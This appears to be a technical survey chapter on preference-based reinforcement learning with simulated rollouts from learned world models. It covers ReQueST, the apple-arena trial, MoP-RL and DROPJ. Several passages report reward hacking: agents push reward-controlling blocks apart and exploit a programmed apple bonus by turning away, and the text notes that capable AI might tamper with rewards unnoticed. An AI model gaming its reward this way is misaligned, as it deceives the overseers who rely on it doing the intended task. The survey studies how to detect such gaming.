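# Preference queries on simulated rollouts from a learned environment model

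## Preference queries, learned dynamics models and simulated rollouts

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer program to act as a person wants by asking the person to compare examples of behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program, or agent, tries out actions and learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. A programmer has to write the rule that computes the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The rule would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Christiano and colleagues instead showed people pairs of short video clips, asked which was better, and fitted a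 reward function to the answers.

If the agent produces the clips by acting in the world, it has to drive a car off the road to get a clip of that happening. A learned model of the environment avoids this. The model is a neural network, trained on past recordings, that predicts what would follow from a given sequence of actions, and the person compares the predicted clips. These predictions can be wrong, in which case the person is judging something that would never have happened.

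### States, trajectories and rewards

For a car that must stay on a road, the state at a given moment is everything needed to predict what comes next: position, heading, speed and the shape of the road ahead. An action is a setting of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives a probability to each possible action. As the car drives, it produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, and the number of steps in it is the horizon, H. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory; Christiano and colleagues used segments of one to two seconds. Often the agent has only camera images, and a single image leaves out part of the state, such as speed. The general formulation in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore makes the policy depend on the whole history of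 images and actions.

A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. The return R of a trajectory or segment is the sum of those numbers over its steps. The method assumes that the labeller, the person who answers the queries, judges by a reward function that nobody can observe directly. The reward model is a neural network trained to approximate that function.

To connect returns with answers, most of this literature uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two clips A and B,

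P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(R(A) − R(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal returns give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A pulls ahead. Chess players will recognise the idea from Elo ratings, where a difference in points predicts who wins. The reward model supplies the returns, and training adjusts it to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one answer is

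loss = −μ ln P(A preferred to B) − (1 − μ) ln P(B preferred to A).

Here μ is 1 if the labeller chose A, 0 if the labeller chose B, and 0.5 if the two seemed equally good.

Suppose clip A shows the car rounding a bend on the tarmac, clip B shows it cutting the corner over the grass, and the current reward model gives A a return of 2.0 and B a return of 1.0. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers A is sigmoid(1.0), or 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the labeller chooses A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the labeller chooses B. The negative gradient of the loss with respect to the gap R(A) − R(B) is the label (1 for A, 0 for B) minus the predicted probability, so training pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.27 after an answer of A and down with a strength of 0.73 after an answer of B. The unexpected answer therefore has almost three times as strong an effect as the expected one,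 which helps if the reward model is wrong but does harm if the labeller made a mistake.

Christiano and colleagues limited the harm from mistaken labels by assuming that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time. This keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so one mistaken label adds at most about 3.0 to the loss, which is otherwise unbounded. The loss also depends only on the difference in total reward between two clips. Adding the same constant to the reward of every state changes no comparison between clips of equal length, so the labels cannot determine the reward's zero point.

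### Learning the dynamics and rolling them out

A dynamics model is a learned function that predicts the next state or image from the current one and an action. Many papers call it a world model, but Zhu points out that researchers also use that name for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict actions along with observations.

Training a dynamics model requires recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) uses a network that outputs the change in state, which is added to the current state to predict the next one. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and recorded next states, plus a small penalty on large network weights. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf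 and colleagues, 2024) fits a probability distribution over next states by choosing the model under which the recorded transitions are most likely. Both methods use the recorded next state as the training target, so no human judgement is needed at this stage.

The recordings must cover the states and actions that will matter later. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) built a dynamics model for a three-dimensional game about collecting apples. They told the people recording the data to explore and not just eat apples, so that the model would have examples from the whole arena.

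A simulated rollout starts from a state s₀ and a sequence of actions. The model f computes ŝ₁ = f(s₀, a₀), then ŝ₂ = f(ŝ₁, a₁), and so on to the horizon. From the second step onwards, its input state is its own previous prediction, so an error at one step carries into the next. The simplest training schemes measure error only on single steps from recorded states, so they don't cover predictions made from the model's own outputs. Rahtz and colleagues therefore computed their training loss on predictions several steps ahead, to keep long rollouts coherent.

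With images, the model has three parts. An encoder compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, the latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. A decoder turns latent states back into pictures. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, built such a model for Car Racing, a simple game that shows the track from above. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving and trained the encoder and decoder to reconstruct the frames. They then trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to output a probability distribution over the next latent state. Sampling from that distribution and feeding the sample back in produced driving scenes that had never taken place. They used no reward information to train either network.

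Newer systems keep the division and scale up the parts. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes a model of the video game Minecraft that runs fast enough on a single graphics processor for a person to play inside it. The model learned most of what it encodes from video without action labels, and needed only a small amount of labeled video to learn what the controls do.

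Preference queries need a decoder, because labellers must be able to see the rollouts they compare. Some recent models predict latent states without ever reconstructing pixels, so a planner can use them but a labeller can't. Accurate prediction in the latent space is also weak evidence that a model is useful. Zhu gives the extreme case of an encoder that maps every image to the same list of numbers, which makes the predictions perfect but useless.

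An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained five dynamics networks, each on its own random resampling of the recorded data. Such networks tend to give similar predictions where data are plentiful and different ones where data are scarce, so the spread of their predictions, called ensemble disagreement, is used to measure uncertainty due to limited data. This uncertainty is separate from randomness in the environment, which more data would not remove. Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of reward models to pick queries, sending the labeller the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions had the highest variance. If a fraction p of the models ranks clip A above clip B, the variance of these binary predictions is p(1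 − p), which is largest when the models split evenly.

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a dynamics model and a reward model to choose an agent's actions. From the current real state, the controller simulates many action sequences, scores each predicted trajectory with the reward model, executes the beginning of the highest-scoring sequence, and replans from the state it reaches. Rahtz and colleagues simulated 128 random sequences of 100 steps, executed the first 50 actions of the best one, and replanned. In such a system, the same dynamics model is used to generate clips for preference queries and to plan the finished agent's actions, so a flaw in it can harm both the preference data and the agent's behavior.

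### How a simulated query is made

A simulated query is a question to a labeller about one or more simulated rollouts. In the pairwise form, the labeller says which of two rollouts is better. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ran the whole procedure on Car Racing with real users, using a dynamics model they had trained on 600 recorded episodes. In the plain version of their method, labellers give only a preference. In the full version, DROPJ, they also say whether each clip is safe.

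Rollouts can start from a recorded state or from a sample drawn from a second model that generates plausible starting states. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) used the second option in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, which introduced the ReQueST method. Simulation makes it easy to start both clips of a pair from the same state, and Liu and colleagues do so. Christiano and colleagues could not assume that an environment can return to an arbitrary state, so their clips mostly began in different states. As they acknowledged, this makes a comparison harder to interpret. One clip may look better only because it started from a better state.

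The rollout then needs actions, which can be random or come from a policy, a planner, an optimiser that searches for informative rollouts (as in ReQueST), or a person. Kazantzidis and colleagues had a user drive the car inside the model with the arrow keys for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each. At every step, the dynamics model took the user's action and returned the next latent state, which the decoder drew on the screen.

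The program picked pairs of segments at random from these drives, decoded them and played the two clips to the user, who chose one. Each choice took about seven seconds on average, so 500 choices took about an hour. The program stored each pair with its label and fitted the reward model to these data by minimising the cross-entropy loss above. MPC then controlled the car in the actual game. Other methods repeat this loop many times, using each new version of the reward model to generate the next batch of rollouts.

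In DROPJ, the user judges decoded pictures, but the reward model takes the latent state and the network's memory as its input. If the decoder blurs the edge of the road, the user judges the blurred edge, while the fitted reward can depend on anything in the latent state. The reward model of Rahtz and colleagues avoids this mismatch by taking the predicted image as its input.

### Other sources of clips

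Christiano and colleagues took their clips from the agent's own attempts. The policy acted in the environment, people compared clips of its behavior, and the policy continued training against the updated reward. Every clip showed something that had happened, so the clips contained no prediction error. The environments were Atari games and physics simulations of robots, where a crash does no damage. A real car trained this way would have to learn from real crashes.

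Using recorded data can avoid both the crashes and the prediction error. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) proposed OPRL, a method in which the labeller compares segments replayed from an existing dataset. The labeller can compare only recorded behaviour, but a reward fitted to these segments may still describe behaviour that no single recording contains in full.

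Engineers can also write the simulator by hand. In the driving experiments of *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), people compared two simulated trajectories at a time, in queries drawn from a pool of 7,000 computed in advance. The experiments in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) used a two-dimensional driving program and a physics simulation of a robot that throws an object into a basket. These clips are also hypothetical, but a hand-built simulator is wrong where its programmers got the physics wrong or left something out, whereas a learned model tends to be wrong where it has little data. That is a problem for dangerous situations, which usually have few recordings.

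Finally, a program can label pairs of rollouts. Liu and colleagues train a policy to imitate a few demonstrations, run it inside the dynamics model with different amounts of random action mixed in, and rank the less noisy rollout above the noisier one. This ranking gives the reward model a first approximation before any person answers a query. It is different from using a synthetic labeller, a program that stands in for the person in an experiment and answers from a known reward function. Liu and colleagues also used a synthetic labeller for all the preference answers in their experiments. It made no mistakes and skipped pairs that were too close to call.

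Kazantzidis and colleagues argue that a simulated user answering from the game's reward function cannot replace a human for simulated queries in their setting, because that function is defined on the real game and does not correspond to the space in which the dynamics model makes its predictions. Reddy and colleagues nevertheless tested ReQueST with simulated users on the same game. *RENEW* (2026) uses comparisons for a different purpose, with answers about predicted transitions training the dynamics model instead of a reward.

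### Reasons for simulating

The main argument for using simulated rollouts is safety. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, observed that when people can judge only what an agent has done, the agent must visit an unsafe state before anyone can mark it as unsafe. A simulated car can drive into a ditch as often as the labeller needs without causing damage. This makes the labelling safe, but not necessarily the collection of the recordings on which the dynamics model depends. The contractors who explored the arena for Rahtz and colleagues committed a few safety violations. Kazantzidis and colleagues advise including past failures in the recordings, or failures staged under control, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers.

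Simulation also produces rare situations on demand. A hairpin turn that comes up once in a hundred laps can appear in half of the queries, if the model can generate it.

The third reason is that several users can share one dynamics model. The model doesn't encode anyone's preferences, so it can serve new tasks in the same environment, as Chua and colleagues note. Liu and colleagues propose spreading the effort of building it over many people with different preferences. Rahtz and colleagues used 160 person-hours of recorded play for their dynamics model and 10 person-hours of feedback for their reward model. Based on those figures, a second user with different preferences would add 10 person-hours instead of 170.

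Some data are also too sensitive to replay. Pace and colleagues use the example of intensive care, where a wrong treatment can kill and experimenting on patients is unacceptable. A clinician could compare model-generated courses of treatment without opening any patient's record. This protects privacy only partially at best, because a model can memorise and reproduce parts of its training data.

### Labels and curves in place of pairs

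Some of the main studies of simulated rollouts asked people for labels or reward values instead of comparisons. Reddy and colleagues showed a single rollout and asked for each transition to be labelled good, unsafe or neutral. They mention in a footnote that pairwise comparisons would work in principle. Rahtz and colleagues asked people to draw a curve with the mouse under a 50-frame clip to give the reward at each moment, between −1 and 1. This took about 90 seconds per clip.

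The formats differ a good deal in effort. Kazantzidis and colleagues measured 1.7 seconds for a single label, so labelling every step of a 50-step segment took around 80 seconds, compared with seven for a choice between two clips. The slower formats provide much more information per clip because the labeller marks the bad moment, whereas a preference reflects only the sum over the clip. These studies' findings about rollout quality also apply to pairwise queries, but their counts of how many answers a reward model needs transfer less easily.

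### A dynamics model that is poor at sharp turns

Suppose the car's recordings are mostly of straights and gentle bends. The dynamics model fits these well but has been trained on few sharp turns. This defect is realistic, since Kazantzidis and colleagues' model "could barely recreate turns" when they retrained it on 25 episodes instead of 600.

A simulated query at a hairpin compares two rollouts that start from the same state, 30 metres before the bend. In rollout A the car keeps its speed, and in rollout B it brakes. On the actual road, the actions in A would put the car on the grass. The model's training data includes no recording of a car sliding out of a hairpin, so in the simulated rollout the car follows the tarmac round at full speed. The labeller sees two clips in which the car stays on the road, and it gets further in A.

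## Optimising rollouts to be informative: ReQueST

ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation) searches for informative rollouts rather than choosing actions at random. In the driving model, random actions would mostly produce clips of the car weaving along a straight or running onto the verge. After a few dozen, the labeller would mostly be confirming what the reward model already predicts, and a clip of the car entering the hairpin at full speed might never come up. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues introduced ReQueST in 2019 and tested it with synthetic labellers, and Rahtz and colleagues tried it with people in 2022. Later methods start from this design but replace much of it.

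### The trajectory model and the reward ensemble

ReQueST begins with recordings, such as random driving or safe driving by an expert, and uses them to train a model of starting states and a dynamics model. The dynamics model outputs a probability distribution over next states instead of a single prediction. Together the two models assign a probability to any trajectory τ:

p(τ) = p(s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

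Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per step. A single impossible jump, such as a car moving ten metres sideways between two frames, adds a large negative term and makes the whole trajectory improbable. When the observations are images, the states in the formula are latent states.

The reward model is an ensemble of classifiers. Each network takes a transition and outputs a probability for each of the labels good, unsafe and neutral. The program averages these probabilities over the networks, multiplies each average by a fixed reward for that label, and adds the results. For example, with rewards of 1 for good, −1 for unsafe and 0 for neutral, average probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 give a predicted reward of 0.5.

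The program then repeats a loop in which it synthesises a batch of rollouts, the labeller labels every transition in them, and the networks train on all the labels collected so far. Leike and Reddy say the loop ends when the user is satisfied with the reward model. An agent acts in the real environment only after that, using MPC.

### The query objective

To synthesise a rollout, the program looks for the trajectory that maximises

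J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

J(τ) is an estimate of how useful a label on τ would be for training the reward model, and λ is a constant that the user sets. The optimiser can adjust the states as well as the actions, whereas in an ordinary rollout the states follow from the actions. It can therefore put the car somewhere the dynamics model would not have taken it, but doing so lowers log p(τ).

A simple example shows how λ limits a rollout's departure from the model's predictions. Suppose the dynamics model predicts the car's next position as a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Ending up a distance d from the mean lowers the log-probability by d²/(2σ²). If J rises by g for every metre of departure, the optimiser maximises gd − λd²/(2σ²), so the best departure is d = gσ²/λ. With g = 2 and σ = 0.5 metres, this is half a metre when λ = 1 and five centimetres when λ = 10. Departures are also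 larger where σ is larger, because the model's predictions are less certain there.

At λ = 0, states don't have to follow from one another, so the program can show the labeller any sequence of states. As λ grows, the departures shrink towards zero and the rollout becomes feasible, meaning that each state follows from the one before according to the dynamics model. A feasible rollout can still be wrong about the world. The rollout in which the car follows the tarmac round the hairpin at full speed is feasible because the dynamics model predicts that.

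ReQueST uses four versions of J. The last column of the table gives the Car Racing clips that Reddy and colleagues obtained with settings that favour realism.

| Version of J | What the optimiser seeks | What the labels can correct | Clip in Car Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Transitions on which the reward networks disagree | Rewards that the labels so far leave open | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
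| High reward | The highest total predicted reward | Bad behaviour that the reward model scores highly | The car drives down the road and takes a turn |
| Low reward | The lowest total predicted reward | Missing examples of unsafe states | The car leaves the road as quickly as possible |
| Novelty | Trajectories unlike those already labelled | Regions with no labels at all | The car stays still |

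J measures uncertainty by how far each network's probabilities lie from the ensemble average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Suppose one network gives a transition a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe, and another gives the reverse. The average is 50–50, and each network's divergence from it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If both networks had predicted 50–50, the average would be just as uncertain, but the divergence would be zero and the optimiser would not favour this transition. That is sensible if the transition is a borderline case that more labels would not settle.

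Networks can also agree on a wrong prediction, especially far from any labelled example. The novelty version guards against this because it ignores predicted rewards. Weakening the realism setting also changes this version most. When Reddy and colleagues weakened it to get more informative queries, the other three kinds of clip became more extreme but stayed recognisable, while the novelty query headed for the white space beyond the edge of the map.

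### Why high-reward queries expose reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that the reward model scores highly but the person would not. An agent that plans with MPC is prone to it because it picks whichever action sequence has the highest predicted reward. If the reward model wrongly gives a high score to an unusual region of the state space, the planner will head for that region whenever it finds a way there.

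Generating a high-reward query involves nearly the same search, but before the agent has acted. Suppose the reward model has learned from early labels that grey surfaces are good. The optimiser finds a rollout in which the car leaves the track to circle a grey car park. The labeller marks those transitions as unsafe and the retrained model scores them low, so the optimiser has to find a different rollout for the next high-reward query. Once these queries show only driving that the labeller approves of, there is some reason to expect the same from the deployed planner. This colour confusion is plausible. Kazantzidis and colleagues suspected that their Car Racing reward model equated grey with road and green with grass, because driving stayed competitive when they changed one colour and got much worse when they changed both.

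The check can miss a better rollout that a planner might later find, because gradient descent makes small improvements to a starting guess and can settle on one that is merely good. The check also tests only the reward model. If the optimiser produced the full-speed rollout at the hairpin, the label would only confirm the dynamics model's mistake.

### The 2019 experiments

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks, with three random seeds and a synthetic labeller throughout. In the simplest, the agent's action is to name the handwritten digit in an image from MNIST. The second was navigating a flat square map with a goal region and a trap. The third was Car Racing, where the agent has to cover as many road patches as possible and keep off the grass.

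The navigation task deliberately started the agent in the lower left corner during training, near the goal, and in the upper right corner during testing, near the trap. If a method gets its clips by running an agent in the training environment, the agent soon finds the goal and stops exploring, so the method collects no labels near the trap. Leike and Reddy report that reward models learned this way missed the trap and wrongly extended the goal region. Agents trained with these methods had crash rates between 70% and 90% in the test. ReQueST's crash rate began at around 90% and fell almost to zero as the number of queries grew. Its success rate settled between 60% and 80%, so some agents avoided the trap but still missed the goal.

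In Car Racing, ReQueST reached a reward of nearly 1,700, while the comparison methods stayed below 1,000. Even with three seeds, these gaps are large enough to be convincing evidence that optimised rollouts can beat both random rollouts and an agent's own attempts when the labels are perfect. Human labellers, unlike the synthetic one used here, can get tired and may have to guess what a blurry image shows.

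The best value of λ was different in each task. In navigation, infeasible queries worked best, but Reddy and colleagues had designed the task to favour them. A feasible rollout from the training start must cross most of the map before it can yield a label near the trap, whereas an unconstrained one can be near the trap from the first step. The synthetic labeller could also score any point on the map correctly, including points the agent could not reach, but a person may not be able to score an impossible image correctly.

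In MNIST, an intermediate λ worked best. This fits the trade-off in the formula, since a very small λ allows images that are no longer digits and a very large one yields ordinary digits that the networks probably recognise already. In Car Racing, feasible rollouts worked best. Car Racing is the only one of the three tasks with both images and long sequences of actions, so it is the best guide to how people hope to use simulated queries, though it is still one game. How useful each of the four versions of J was also depended on the task and the number of labels already collected, so the experiments give no general ranking of them.

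### An objection about unsafe recordings

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the method for the Alignment Newsletter in January 2020, liked the active choice of queries but did not accept that the method lets anyone train an agent without visiting unsafe states. The recordings in the experiments came from a random policy, which is bound to visit some. Recordings of careful people would avoid that, but he argued that a model trained on them would assign all its probability to safe behaviour, so its rollouts would never show anything unsafe and the reward model would never learn what to avoid. The finished agent would then have to keep imitating the people recorded, or it would eventually do something dangerous. Shah thought it possible but unlikely that the model would generalise correctly to unsafe states.

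A low λ partly helps, because it lets the optimiser choose states to which the trajectory model assigns low probability. It doesn't help much with images, because the decoder still has to draw those states and was trained on no images of them. This left open whether safe recordings are enough, which the 2022 trial tested in an experiment.

### The apple-collection trial

Rahtz and colleagues applied ReQueST to a three-dimensional arena, which the agent sees in first-person images of 96 by 72 pixels. The agent eats apples by moving close to them. Two apples are in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a switch. An episode lasts at most 900 steps, or about 15 seconds.

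The arena came in two versions. The first had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as a safety violation. The second, about reward tampering, contained two red blocks, and the distance between them determined the reward sent to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. An agent could get a high reward without eating anything by pushing the blocks apart, but touching either block was a violation. Each version came in three sizes, with less room for error in the smaller ones.

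Twenty contractors explored for eight hours each, producing 15,000 trajectories and about 10 million frames to train the dynamics model. They steered with a keyboard, which offers only a few fixed actions, so the program randomly varied the strength of each action. Otherwise, the training data would have lacked the in-between actions that an optimiser tends to propose. Training took about two weeks on eight GPUs.

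For the first round of feedback, the dynamics model generated 500 rollouts from random actions. One contractor spent eight hours drawing reward curves for 50-step clips of them. The contractor was told to make the curve rise as the agent nears the closest visible apple and drop straight to the minimum when the agent gets close to the edge or a red block, and to draw zero if the picture was too blurred to make out.

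The second round used 100 rollouts optimised for the highest reward and 100 for the lowest, as predicted by the reward model from the first round, and took two more hours of drawing. Rahtz and colleagues used only two of the four versions of J, leaving out uncertainty and novelty. Their optimiser adjusted only the actions, following the gradient of the predicted reward back through the reward model and the dynamics model. Every rollout was therefore feasible, as it would be with an infinitely large λ.

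Because the curves give more reward the closer the agent is to an apple, the best policy would have been to walk up to one and stand there. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a programmed bonus of 100 points, a part of the reward that did not come from people. The agent received this bonus whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, which usually meant that an apple had just vanished because the agent had eaten it.

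### Results of the trial

In the arena with the cliff edge, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent moving at random ate one and fell off in about half of its episodes. The main comparison was with a model-free agent, which learns by trial and error and has no dynamics model. It received the true rewards and ate all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer safety violations during training. All of them were mistakes the contractors made while recording the exploration data, and Rahtz and colleagues say that they had not tried very hard to prevent these.

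The model-free agent is a weak baseline for safety. It lost one point for a fall, the same as it gained for an apple, and when Rahtz and colleagues raised the penalty to 5 or 10, it failed to learn the task. An agent trained with a method designed for safe exploration might have fallen less often, but such methods usually need extra information, such as a programmed definition of what is unsafe, and ReQueST is meant for tasks where nobody can supply that.

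With the red blocks, the model-free agent barely attempted the task. It learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward at the maximum until the episode ended, so eating apples then made no difference. Only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task. That agent's rewards came from a model fitted to the contractor's curves, so moving the blocks did not increase its reward, and the contractor had also marked being close to a block as bad. The agent still touched blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were in the way.

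To test whether the contractors' accidents had been necessary, Rahtz and colleagues deleted every recording that contained a violation and repeated the whole procedure with a new dynamics model, new clips and new reward curves. The agent's safety in the test did not change significantly in either version of the arena, which answers Shah's objection for this kind of hazard. The remaining recordings still included views from near the edge, and the instructions counted being near the edge as a failure, so the reward model could learn to assign low reward there without any example of a fall. An agent can't learn to avoid a danger this way if the danger has no visible margin around it.

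A second variant went back to the three labels of the 2019 version, and its agents barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random rollouts showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had few examples of success. Rahtz and colleagues suspected that optimisation had also become harder, because only a large and very specific change to the actions would alter the predicted label, but the reward models were too poor for them to check. Pairwise comparisons might have worked better on the same clips, because a labeller can prefer the clip that ends nearer to an apple even when the agent eats nothing in either.

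Rahtz and colleagues also measured how much data each model needs. For the dynamics model, they generated 100,000 trajectories from random actions and trained networks on portions of different sizes. The prediction error on held-out trajectories fell smoothly following a power law, with each doubling of the data reducing the error by roughly the same proportion. For the reward model, using more than about 250 of the 700 reward curves did not further improve the agent's performance.

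### What went wrong, and in which model

The agent missed an apple in most episodes. In an appendix, Rahtz and colleagues describe two ways they could trace its failures. They could load the dynamics model with the real situation in which the agent had got stuck, steer from there by keyboard and watch a graph of the predicted reward. They could also look at the rollouts that the planner had considered and rejected. In one case the agent saw an apple and turned away from it. Some of the rejected rollouts went to the apple, so the planner had considered the right actions. The fault was in the reward model, which had not responded to the apple.

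The dynamics model failed in two ways. First, its images were blurred in places, apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and in long rollouts the whole scene sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. Second, if the red blocks were out of view in the first frame, the model generated blocks at arbitrary positions, so Rahtz and colleagues made the agent start every episode facing the blocks. Even the model trained on all 100,000 random trajectories still produced some blurred and incoherent images. By then the gains from more data were levelling off, and Rahtz and colleagues concluded that the network's design was probably the main obstacle.

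In rare cases, the reward model failed to detect an apple in plain view. More often, its output flickered when an apple shimmered, didn't rise steadily as the agent approached, or was slightly too low to trigger the bonus. The dynamics model may have caused most of these errors. Contractors who have to judge distances in its blurred clips will draw inconsistent reward curves, and a reward model trained on those curves will be inconsistent too. Rahtz and colleagues suspected this, but they couldn't rule out that people simply find it hard to draw precise reward values.

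The programmed bonus also led to reward hacking. The agent would walk up to an apple, which raised the predicted reward above 0.7, and then turn sharply away. With the apple out of sight, the prediction collapsed, and the program awarded the 100 points as if the agent had eaten it. The agent then turned back and repeated this. The high-reward queries could not have revealed the problem, because the optimiser searched for high values of the learned reward and the bonus was a separate rule applied afterwards. A query can expose reward hacking only if its objective includes everything the deployed agent will maximise.

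Another weakness is how Rahtz and colleagues chose their reward models. In principle, a user could run the finished agent in a learned simulator to check that it is safe, but their dynamics models did not stay coherent for a whole episode or match the arena closely enough for that. The reward model's error on held-out curves was also a poor guide, as it correlated only weakly with how well the agent did. They therefore picked the training settings by running agents in the actual arena and seeing which did best, and they acknowledge that nobody could do this in a real-world application. The count of training violations covers only the contractors' mistakes, so it leaves out any violations in those trial runs. A user who had to choose settings without such runs would probably end up with a worse agent than the one in the results.

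### Limits and later changes

Rahtz and colleagues name three conditions for the method to work, the first of which is enough safe exploration data. Twenty contractors could share the task of collecting this data because anyone can walk around an arena, but few people can fly a helicopter safely. For aerobatics, the model would need recordings of the manoeuvres themselves, not just general exploration.

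The task also needs states that are nearly unsafe. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its gripper. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording drops of plastic cups and hoping that the dynamics model generalises, or relying on an agent that stays close enough to behaviour people have approved. The second option won't always work. The red blocks, for example, stood between the agent and the apples, so the agent had to know to avoid them.

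Finally, ReQueST relies on people to recognise danger. A cliff edge is easy to recognise, but a more capable AI system might tamper with its rewards in ways that no labeller would notice in a clip.

Dynamics models have improved a great deal since 2022, when the simulator was the weakest part of the system and the simulated scene could lose coherence within a 15-second episode. In 2025, Hafner and colleagues trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of Minecraft, and it was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game from recorded data alone. *SafeDojo* (2026), which is closer to the aims of ReQueST, trains robot policies inside an interactive video model so that no real robot has to collide with anything. It keeps the task reward separate from the cost of unsafe behaviour and limits that cost during training, whereas ReQueST combines them into a single number. The video model still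 accumulates errors over long rollouts.

Optimising the rollouts has proved less successful. The labeller has to wait while the program computes each new batch. When Kazantzidis and colleagues ran ReQueST with real users on Car Racing, one 50-step clip took more than three minutes to generate. Later methods also ask for preferences between two clips instead of a label for every transition. MoP-RL keeps ReQueST's loop but uses a planner to produce the rollouts, while DROPJ drops the loop and has a person drive the car inside the model.

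## Rollouts taken from a planner or from a person steering the model

MoP-RL (model-based preference-based reinforcement learning), Liu and colleagues' method, shows the labeller some of the rollouts that its planner would otherwise discard. DROPJ uses rollouts that a person produces by steering the model. Neither method needs the separate optimiser that makes ReQueST's users wait.

### Clips from the cross-entropy method

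MoP-RL plans with the cross-entropy method, which searches by repeated sampling. For the car, it might begin by drawing the steering value at each step from a normal distribution with mean 0 (straight ahead) and standard deviation 0.5. It draws a batch of sequences this way, runs each one through the dynamics model from the current state and adds up the predicted rewards. It then keeps the highest-scoring sequences (the elites) and computes the mean and standard deviation of their steering values at each step. If the elites steer a little to the right at the first step, with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2, it draws the first steering values of the next batch from that narrower distribution. After several iterations, the samples cluster around one plan. The agent executes the first action of the average plan and then replans.

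Once per episode, at a random moment, the program saves some elite rollouts from the planner's last iteration and some non-elite rollouts from each earlier one. Rollouts from the last iteration alone would make poor queries because they are nearly identical. Some early rollouts show a car swerving or braking for no reason. The late ones show whatever the current reward model rates highest, so they serve the same purpose as ReQueST's high-reward queries.

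Liu and colleagues say that these clips need no extra computation, but that is true only because MoP-RL's agent acts in the real environment throughout the preference phase and has to plan anyway. Unlike ReQueST's agent, it acts on a half-trained reward model between queries, which is harmless in a simulated maze but wouldn't be in a real car. Kazantzidis and colleagues also consider the planning a significant overhead, since the labeller still has to wait for each new round of clips.

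The planner adds a novelty bonus to the predicted reward. The bonus is based on the error of a network trained to reproduce the output of a second network with fixed random weights. This error is large in states unlike those the agent has visited. The bonus helps the agent explore, but it also draws rollouts towards states with few recordings, where the dynamics model tends to be least accurate.

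### Choosing pairs by information gain

The program picks the pairs of saved rollouts that should reveal most about the labeller's reward function. The natural rule of asking the question whose answer is hardest to predict can produce questions nobody can answer. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) gave the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. To split the range in half, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. They also proved that a popular rule of this type, volume removal, gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical clips.

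Their alternative, which MoP-RL adopts, is to maximise the information gain. For an answer y and an unknown reward function r,

I(r; y) = H(y) − E[H(y | r)],

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a two-way answer with probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which runs from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for an even chance. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the labeller will choose. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the reward function, averaged over the reward functions it considers possible. It is high when the labeller would find the choice close. MoP-RL uses an ensemble of reward networks as its sample of possible reward functions.

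With two networks, the calculation for three pairs of driving clips might look like this:

| Pair of clips | Probability of preferring the first, by network | H(y) | Average H(y \| r) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed or braking into a bend | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Two almost identical bends | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Road or grass, after many labels | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

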